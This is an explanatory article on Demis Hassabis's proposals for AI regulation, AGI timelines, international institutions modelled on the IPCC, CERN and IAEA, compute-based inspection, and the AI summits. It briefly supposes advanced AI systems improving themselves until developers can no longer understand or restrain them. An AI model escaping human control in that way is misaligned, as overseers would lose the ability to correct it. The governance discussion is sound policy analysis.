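# Demis Hassabis's proposals for AI regulation and international AGI governance

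## Why Hassabis wants AI regulated

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he ran it until August 2026. Before DeepMind, he was a chess prodigy and a video-game developer, and he earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. He has urged AI companies to take more care since before the release of ChatGPT, and he argues that the most advanced systems need rules that bind every company and country building them.

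Hassabis's job has changed to fit that concern. In August 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI.

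Hassabis uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he suggested testing whether a system could have arrived at general relativity from the information Einstein had. This standard is more demanding than that of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) summarised as technology that does most economically valuable tasks better than people. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that builds such models. Google's frontier models are called Gemini.

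### The objection to "move fast and break things"

Hassabis gave his best-known warning in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, in an interview that TIME published in January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said. "Move fast and break things" was an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release a product first and fix its faults later. A generation of start-ups copied this approach, which helped Facebook grow to three billion users but left the company unprepared when disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide spread on its platform.

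Hassabis thought AI was close to producing tools that could harm civilisation itself, and releasing first and repairing later makes sense only when the damage is small enough to repair. He compared many people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". The comparison is about ignorance more than malice, because people who do not know a material is dangerous will not take precautions with it, and those nearby have no say in the matter. TIME described a case from the same period in which researchers building an AI system to design medicines found that it could as easily design deadly chemicals.

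On 30 May 2023 he went further and signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who lead the two main rival labs, signed it too. The statement gave no reasons and proposed no measures, but Hassabis has discussed both in interviews.

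### From AGI to rules that bind everyone

Hassabis's argument for regulation starts from how soon he expects AGI. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that it was perhaps five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035, which was cautious by industry standards. A year later he thought AGI very likely within five years, according to a Chinese report by 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he put the date at around 2030, give or take a year. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reported that by October he had shortened his estimate again, to two to three years, which points to late 2028 or 2029.

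In eighteen months, the early end of his range moved forward by about a year and a half, and the late end by more than five years. These forecasts are one expert's judgements and could be too early or too late. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact year, because countries usually take many years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and even his longest forecast left about ten.

He also expects AGI to have very large effects. At Stanford he described it as having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade. He attached no unit to either figure, so they convey only a sense of scale. He expects great benefits, above all cures for diseases, so he wants to govern the technology rather than stop it.

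Hassabis is concerned about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Anyone from an individual to a hostile state could use a system built for medicine to make toxins. And as systems act more on their own and begin to improve themselves, their developers may no longer be able to understand or restrain them. The two dangers call for different precautions. Against misuse, as Perrigo explained, Hassabis favours testing models for dangerous capabilities, widening access gradually and keeping the weights of the most powerful models private. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a developer cannot withdraw it once the weights are published. Loss of control is a less settled problem because researchers do not yet know how to make a system reliably follow human intentions.

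Hassabis says nobody knows how likely the second kind of disaster is. He told Perrigo that very able researchers disagree about it, which he took as a sign that the field cannot yet quantify the risk. He granted that some things had turned out easier than the pessimists expected, but he still considers the risk significant and wants researchers to measure it before AGI arrives. He asks first for time to do this, and he thinks competition is using that time up. This request is less open to the fair objection that an unmeasured risk is weak ground for restricting a whole industry.

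#### The race

At Stanford, Hassabis described a "double race". Companies are competing in what he called perhaps the most ferocious competitive environment there has ever been, and the United States and China are also competing with each other. He had wanted AI to be developed more slowly in a shared research centre like CERN, even if AGI came ten years later. Then language models turned out to be far more effective than he had expected, chatbots made them a commercial product, and investment surged. He says AI is now advancing faster than our understanding of it.

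Hassabis described the labs' position as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an invented example, two labs each have a new model and can either spend six months testing it or release it at once. If both test, each gains 3. If both release at once, each gains 1, because neither pulls ahead and the danger is greater. If only one releases at once, it gains 4 and the careful lab gains 0. Whatever the other lab does, each gains 1 more by releasing at once. Both therefore release at once and gain 1 each instead of 3, which is the "race to the bottom" that Hassabis fears.

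The result depends on how much a lab expects its own haste to harm it. Suppose that skipping the tests while its rival tests adds 2 to a lab's expected loss. Releasing at once now yields 2 and testing yields 3, so the lab will test. If the rival is rushing anyway, much of the danger already exists, and the lab's own haste may add only 0.5 to its expected loss. Rushing then yields 0.5 and testing yields 0, so the lab will rush. In this version, each lab tests only if it trusts the other to test.

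Hassabis's description of his rivals fits the second version better. He told the Stanford audience that the leaders of the labs discuss safety with each other and that nobody wants a catastrophe. If he is right about them, a regulator may help most by giving each lab good evidence that the others are testing too. If they privately think the danger is small, evidence will not be enough and the rules will need penalties. Nobody can yet measure the risk, so both kinds of lab may exist at once.

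DeepMind has felt the pressure itself. Early in 2022 it published research, known as Chinchilla, showing that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Its internal ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind went ahead partly because other people already knew. Withholding the research would therefore have kept little secret, and DeepMind would have lost the credit for it.

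The same reasoning applies to countries. AI systems can spread anywhere, so strict rules in one country do not protect it from a careless developer in another. Hassabis therefore calls for international standards on how developers build these systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. He told Perrigo that the question of cooperation between companies and between countries was what kept him up at night.

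#### "Smart regulation"

Hassabis is wary of ordinary legislation because it dates quickly. He said at Stanford that a rule from two years ago would already be "ancient history" and would almost certainly address the wrong thing. In his view, even the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of necessary checks. He asked for "smart regulation" that can change quickly as the evidence changes, with advice from the leading labs, since they see new capabilities first. According to 澎湃新闻, he repeated in October 2026 that legislating before people understand the technology tends to produce the wrong rules, and added that wrong rules are worse than none.

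This position is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If AGI is two or three years away and the science is still unsettled, waiting for the science may mean having no rules when they matter most. His answer, and the idea behind his July 2026 essay, is a permanent body that can revise its tests as it learns. This would avoid writing today's mistakes into law, but it would also give the regulated companies a large part in deciding what the regulator looks for.

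### A competitor asking for rules

Hassabis helps lead one of the companies he wants to restrain. Paris Marx, a technology critic and podcast host, told TIME that talk of benefits for all humanity leaves out the fact that corporations such as DeepMind's owner must maximise shareholder value. The tension appears in the August 2026 messages to staff, where Hassabis wrote that getting the next steps towards AGI right was critical for humanity and, a few paragraphs later, that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". Pichai wrote in the same announcement that he wanted to accelerate.

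A more pointed version of the charge is that Google, which had fallen behind by the summer of 2026, would gain from anything that slowed the leaders. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model was months late and that the company had lost prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that both rivals had meanwhile released powerful new models. Hassabis himself suggested at Stanford that some of his peers might have ulterior motives for what they say about AI, such as raising money, and others can ask whether he does too.

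The timing of Hassabis's warnings and calls for regulation suggests that they are not purely tactical. Alan Eustace, a former Google senior vice president who led the company's scouting trip to DeepMind, recalled that Hassabis raised the long-term dangers of AI in their first conversation, in 2013. Hassabis called for international standards in April 2025, just after Google had released a model that beat its rivals on many popular measures. He was still calling for rules in 2026, when Google was behind, whereas a purely tactical position would have shifted with the company's fortunes. Whether a particular set of rules would favour Google still depends on their details. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Hassabis defined winning as helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's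 benefit.

His record on military AI is harder to defend. When Google bought DeepMind, he insisted on a contract clause that barred military use of its technology. In 2018 he and DeepMind pledged not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The clause lapsed over several corporate reorganisations. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from Google's principles, as Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, recounted in Transformer. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that the post cited global competition for leadership in AI as the reason, and that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

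Hassabis defended Google's shift on military use of AI within days. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Google's values and intent had not changed, and that the benefits of any use would have to substantially outweigh the risks. Two months later, Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. He said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that freely available models had put much of the technology within anyone's reach, so a refusal by Google would have less effect than before. He also thought his teams had a moral duty to help in cyber defence and biosecurity, where he considered them the best in the world.

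Those are serious reasons to change the policy, but they do not support Hassabis's claim in the same interview that nothing had changed about the principles. The old text banned certain uses outright, while the new one lets Google weigh benefits against harms case by case. Turner, who posts as turntrout, also objected that Hassabis could not both remove the weapons ban and say that the principles were unchanged.

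At a staff meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said he was comfortable supporting elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, TechSpot reported. Google has since gone well beyond those two examples. In April it agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the deal allowed use for "any lawful purpose" and that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against it. The dispute was still going in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she objected to current military contracts rather than a speculative AI apocalypse.

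In 2025, Perrigo asked what Hassabis might give up when AGI is close if he could not keep this red line while it was distant. Yet the episode also supports Hassabis's own theory, since the company withdrew its promise as competition grew and named competition as the reason. Voluntary commitments from frontier labs, including his own, therefore look like a poor substitute for rules that the labs cannot rewrite. The episode is also a reason to be wary of the part of his plan that would have the labs help write those rules.

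## The scientific panel, research centre and inspectorate he proposed

In October 2023, about a week before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, Hassabis told the Guardian how countries might start to govern AI together. He wanted to borrow from three existing institutions in turn. DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quoted him as saying that the world should start with "a scientific and research agreement with reports", like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Later he hoped for an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Perhaps one day there would also be a body "which actually audits these things", like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He added that none of these analogies applied directly to AI, though each held lessons.

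Governments would have to commit more at each stage. They would give only some of their scientists' time to the panel, but they would have to fund the research centre and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Starting with the easiest stage is a sensible way to build trust, but it is slow. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force in 1970. Hassabis's latest forecast puts AGI two to three years away, which leaves no time to build the three bodies one after another.

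*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, described four possible bodies and the weak points of each. Three of its eleven authors worked at Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind. The paper's expert commission, safety research project and governance organisation roughly match the three bodies Hassabis listed in October. He did not include the fourth, which would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.

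By spring 2025 Hassabis had expanded his plan. *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) reported that he was calling for a CERN-style centre for AGI research and a body like the IAEA to monitor and control development. That year he also spoke of an umbrella organisation above both, a kind of technical United Nations in which many countries would decide how to use the systems. The research centre had changed most, since in 2023 it was to study safety while companies built the models. A "CERN for AGI" would do frontier AGI research itself, so it would either compete with those companies or replace them.

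### A panel to establish the facts

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who state what the literature supports and with how much confidence. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then go through the summary with the scientists line by line, and they can change the wording only where the underlying report supports the change. The procedure is laborious, but a government that has approved every line will find it awkward to dispute the findings later.

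An AI panel would do the same for questions such as what frontier models can do, how they might cause harm and whether the safeguards work. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had already called for a similar body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Three days after DailyAI's report, both men and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put their names to a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), under which the panel would assess and validate the scientific evidence. Heads of rival labs could probably agree on this because a panel that only reports does not stop anyone from releasing a model.

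An international report and a UN panel now do much of what Hassabis asked for. Governments at the 2023 summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals and report every year. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

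Ho and colleagues had foreseen how the two would differ. They thought a panel with broad political representation might struggle to reach scientific agreement on so disputed a subject, and that looser groups of advisers, with less political authority, might keep up better. Bengio's group has been quick, publishing shorter updates between editions when the field moved too fast for its yearly schedule in autumn 2025. The UN panel can claim to speak for more of the world, but the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026, before the panel had written anything. That vote matters more than a single vote usually would because most of the leading frontier labs are American.

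The analogy with climate science is weakest on evidence. Climate scientists work from temperature records and satellite data that anyone can check, and they had decades of research behind them when the IPCC began in 1988. The companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them. A panel will learn about new capabilities late if it reads only published papers, and relying on the labs for early results will let them choose what it sees. An IPCC assessment also takes five to seven years, which is longer than Hassabis now expects AGI to take.

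His choice of the IPCC as a model is also awkward. He told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and could not afford the same delay with AI, but the IPCC existed for most of that delay. He seems to have grown more pessimistic about the precedent since. He told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and gave climate as an example of how hard such agreement is. Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to matter, and that new technology would have to solve the problem. If he is right, a lack of scientific consensus was not what held back climate action, and an AI panel could do its job perfectly and change little. The more modest case for a panel is that governments are unlikely to pay for a laboratory or admit inspectors without an agreed account of the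 danger.

### A shared laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its member states pay according to national income, each has a vote on its council, and physicists from around the world use the machines. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

Ho and colleagues described a research centre close to the one Hassabis wanted in 2023. Their "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models to study. They warned that the project might not get good enough access to the models, because the companies that own them have secrets to protect. It might also draw safety researchers away from frontier labs, where they can influence a model while their colleagues are building it. Neither difficulty rules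 out the project, since governments could, for example, make access a legal condition of selling a model, and researchers could divide their time between the project and the labs.

Part of this already exists. Chatham House, a London policy institute, said the first summits led Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada to set up national AI safety institutes, which began to sign agreements with one another, but that there was still no single global institution to promote or research safer AI. The national institutes test models that others have built, which is far short of a laboratory where countries do the work together.

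The 2025 version is far more ambitious. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis described the world's best minds collaborating on the "final steps" to AGI, with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what people want from the technology. In this version, the shared centre would do the most dangerous work itself, slowly and in view of its members. Whether it would make anyone safer depends on who joins, who owns the results and what happens to the private labs.

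Hassabis speaks of worldwide membership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies, including the United States, in which several governments would sponsor and oversee the work. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble than a global one and could end the rivalry between American labs. The rivalry with China would continue and might intensify, because the Chinese government would face one well-funded opponent instead of several that compete with each other. A project that included China would address both rivalries, but it would require the two governments to share the technology that each is most anxious to keep from the other.

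CERN is least useful as a guide on ownership. It can publish everything because nobody can do much harm with results such as a measurement of the Higgs boson. Hassabis wants developers to keep the weights of the most powerful models private, so a CERN for AGI could not publish its main product. It would need guards, vetted staff and rules about which members could use the system and for what purposes. Ho and colleagues mention a closer precedent, the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working.

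Private companies also complicate the comparison with CERN. CERN never had to persuade businesses to stop building accelerators, because they weren't profitable. Its annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, whereas Alphabet alone spent roughly $90 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly for computing. If the private labs carried on, a CERN for AGI would be one more competitor, and probably a poorly funded one. If it replaced them, their governments would have to forbid the most advanced work elsewhere or buy the companies out. Hassabis has said little in public about which of these he has in mind. At Stanford in 2026 he spoke of the shared centre mostly as the way he would have liked AGI to be built.

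Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and was another of Ho's co-authors, supports a CERN for AI. He once told an audience that the main obstacle was that it might go against some parties' interests. He later decided that this answer was wrong, and in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* he blamed the lack of progress on the lack of a proposal detailed enough to show companies and countries why joining would suit them. He may be too generous, because a lab that expects to reach AGI first would give up its lead by joining, even if a good plan removed its doubts about cost and management. Forethought wants the detailed work done now for a different reason, which is that some event could suddenly change political opinion and governments would then use whatever plan was ready.

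"CERN for AI" also has a European meaning, which has little to do with Hassabis's. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European scientists and companies could train advanced models, and compared the scheme to CERN. The scheme is meant to help Europe catch up. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, belongs mainly to this European debate, although a Google DeepMind policy researcher is among the experts it lists. A European centre could do valuable safety research, but it would also add a competitor and so speed up the race that Hassabis wants to slow.

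### Counting chips instead of uranium

Much of the IAEA inspectors' work is accounting. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its records with what they weigh and measure on site, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look mainly for losses big enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium. The method works because the material is scarce, hard to produce and impossible to duplicate, so whatever is missing from one place must be somewhere else.

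Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A few companies make them, and a large training run needs so many that it is hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so finishing in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a town. An inspector could find such a site using electricity records and satellite photographs.

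Inspectors who find the chips still don't know what they are computing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines they trust, and check that they get the same weights. If a developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. For a training run with a thousand intervals, inspectors would be repeating only 6% of the work.

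This would catch a developer who lied about a training run that inspectors knew of, but it would not find a run at an undeclared site. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities until the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it. The agency later obtained wider powers to visit undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate would need such powers from the start, and would need them more over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 3,200 in two years and 320 in four, and 320 chips fit in a large room. An inspectorate could restrain the most advanced models for a while, but training a model with any given dangerous capability would eventually take too few chips for inspectors to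 detect.

Model weights are even harder to account for. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Someone can also train a second model to imitate the first one's answers without touching the file. Material accounting solves neither problem. Good security at the labs can prevent some thefts, and an inspectorate could usefully check that security, but it could not promise to recover a leaked model.

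Inspection also puts secrets at risk. Ho and colleagues expected some states to fear that inspectors would pass information to their rivals, and others to fear that their rivals would cheat. They suggested that automated monitoring might examine large training runs without revealing their contents. They also noted that negotiations over verification are difficult even when they succeed, as with chemical weapons, and often fail, as with biological weapons. The failure over biological weapons is discouraging for AI, because in both fields dangerous work uses much the same equipment as useful work.

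Another problem with the nuclear model, and perhaps the most serious, is that IAEA inspectors spend most of their effort on countries without the bomb, whereas AI inspectors would need to focus on the two leading countries, the United States and China. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, along with three others, and lets all five choose which of their sites to open. The IAEA could also offer help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections. Ho and colleagues looked for similar inducements, such as giving members access to advanced AI or banning AI imports from non-members. These might work on most of the world, but the United States and China already have the technology, and about the only thing either could gain from inspections is confidence that the other is complying.

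### Who would decide

The scientific panel could establish the facts, the research centre could build the system, and the inspectorate could detect violations. Hassabis presumably added the umbrella body because none of these three could decide what the system is for or how much risk the world should accept to get it. He has not said publicly how countries would vote in the umbrella body, or what would happen to a country that ignored its decisions.

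*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the United Nations University, gives some idea of what such a body might do. It recommended that the UN's advisory body on AI consult countries on how much global risk from AI is acceptable and press for a halt to dangerous research. It also recommended that leading companies submit their safety plans to international scrutiny. A UN body can do these things by persuasion, but enforcement is harder. When the IAEA finds a country in breach of its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under the same arrangement, those two countries could block action against themselves, even though they are the ones an AI body would most need to restrain.

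Membership involves a similar trade-off. Ho and colleagues thought a small group of like-minded countries could decide faster but might find it harder to bring in other countries later. They suggested small groups might have to deal with urgent risks at first. Hassabis's shortened forecast also supports starting with a small group, and in his July 2026 essay he proposed starting with a body led by the United States.

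### The pause

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange that Robert Wright quoted in his newsletter and New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprinted. He went on to describe his CERN for AI. Hassabis sees the two ideas as linked, because a pause would give the labs time to finish the work jointly instead of separately.

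AI safety campaigners applauded the answer. Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon. That is fair, but Hassabis could have opposed a pause even if everyone joined, on the grounds that it would delay cures for diseases. Because he didn't, anyone who assembles such an agreement can hold him to his answer.

He said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". Taken literally, this gives every country with a capable lab a veto, and it overstates the case. If the leading companies stopped for six months while the others were a year behind, the world would gain six months of safety research and lose little. The leaders would lose part of their lead, but that would not make the pause useless. He is right that for a long pause the leaders would need some way to check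 on everyone else, which would depend on the inspectorate he had put last in 2023, as something for "one day".

He also softened the demand by saying the world would have to agree "at least on some kind of minimum standards", meaning a small set of safety rules that every country and developer would accept. That is much less than a pause, because countries could, for example, agree to test models for their ability to help make biological weapons and still build bigger ones. The United States and China also seem more likely to sign such an agreement than a pause, though Hassabis admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". By July he was proposing that his American-led standards body should be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This would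 let the labs start slowing down before the rest of the world had agreed.

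## The AI summits and cooperation between the US and China

Since 2023, governments have held four large AI summits, where Hassabis could argue for international rules to people who could adopt them. Each summit ended in declarations or promises that were not legally binding. American support for shared rules weakened from one summit to the next, and by late 2026 the United States was discussing AI safety mainly in direct talks with China.

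### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Hassabis supported the first summit from the start. The National (2023) reported that he appeared with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at London Tech Week in June 2023 and called AI "far too big a technology for one country and one company". He said the precautionary principle was the only right approach because there was so much uncertainty and the possible effects were so large.

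The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Google DeepMind, China's government, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. The list includes only organisations, not individuals, but UKTN (2023) listed Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the likely attendees.

On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration assigned developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

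On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. Ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government called this an agreement on "state-led testing", but the text it published, *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate models, under each country's existing laws. No company promised to hand over a model by a certain date, or to hold one back if it did badly in testing. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding.

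China helped to describe the danger but had no part in the testing agreement, the first practical step against it. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that China did not sign, and Rappler reported that Sunak called the countries that did "like-minded".

Two days earlier, Hassabis had argued for including China, while some American and British officials worried about the security risks of inviting it. In a CNBC interview published by NBC Chicago as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*, he said AI was a global technology and that countries needed as much dialogue as possible, "at least on a scientific level". Asked whether DeepMind was open to working with China, he said, "I think we have to talk to everyone at this stage."

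He was also answering Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had accused him, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI and effectively ban open-source models. Hassabis denied it and said the world should start discussing regulation well before the dangers arrived. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not address LeCun's point about who would gain, since a large company can absorb the cost of compulsory tests much more easily than a small one.

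### Seoul, May 2024

At the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The organisers asked much more of companies than at Bletchley, though each company set its own limit and no outside body could enforce it.

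Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the summit opened. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The first version had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. To notice when a model was approaching a level, the company aimed to test its models each time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. If a model reached a level, the company would tighten security for its weights, limit its release, or do both. Hassabis favours the same precautions against misuse, but under the framework his own company sets the levels, runs the tests and judges the results.

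#### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. It did not initially publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this seemed to break a promise Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

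On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter to Hassabis organised by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories. The lawmakers objected to the missing safety report and to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. (Britain founded the institute at Bletchley under an earlier name.) They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

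Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said that outside testers, including the institute, check its models for safety and had checked this one too (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Its reply was therefore accurate about the institute having tested the model, but it omitted the timing, and the main purpose of the Bletchley agreement was testing before release.

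The lawmakers were right about disclosure. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments, but it refused to do so when journalists asked. The late outside testing is less clearly a breach, because the companies had promised to involve independent evaluators only "as appropriate". Google could also argue that the March release was experimental and that its duties began with the final version. The letter's position is stronger, since a model that anyone can use can do harm even if it is labelled experimental.

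Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. In the race Hassabis describes, each lab needs good evidence that its rivals are testing, and the disclosures promised in Seoul could have provided it. Less than a year after those promises, three leading companies were releasing models with little or no such evidence, and the only consequence was bad publicity.

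### Paris, February 2025

The hosts of the third summit, the AI Action Summit, gave more attention to investment and the uses of AI than to catastrophic risk. Hassabis attended on 10 February and shared a stage with Amodei, as the moderator later recalled in A Letter a Day. Google DeepMind had published a revised safety framework six days earlier, the same day Google dropped its ban on weapons work.

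Fifty-eight countries, including China, called for closer coordination on AI governance in the final statement, according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". The British government, by contrast, objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics had already faulted the draft for having no enforceable commitments.

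Hassabis told Axios that week that rules had to be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He had no specific plan for bringing countries together, but said governments, companies, academics and civil society all had to take part. He also thought open-source AI made the problem worse, because publishing a model speeds up research but gives the model to people who would misuse it.

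Four months later, on 2 June, Hassabis spoke at the SXSW London festival. Geo News reported him as saying that an agreement had to be international to be meaningful, because so many countries were researching AI or hosting its data centres, but "unfortunately that's looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". In a CNN interview carried by KION, he said that countries should agree on the fundamentals of how people use AI and limit it to "the good use cases".

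### New Delhi, February 2026

Hassabis spoke at the fourth summit on 19 February 2026. He called it an important meeting point for "international dialogue and hopefully cooperation", New Kerala's *From Humble AI Beginnings to Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported. He was more specific in a Bloomberg interview, where he said he doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming. He asked for some international cooperation or, failing that, "at least minimum standards" for deploying AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

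Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. Local governance works well for child protection or copyright, where a country can set its own rules and bear most of the consequences itself, but not for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the people at risk may live under a different government from the developer.

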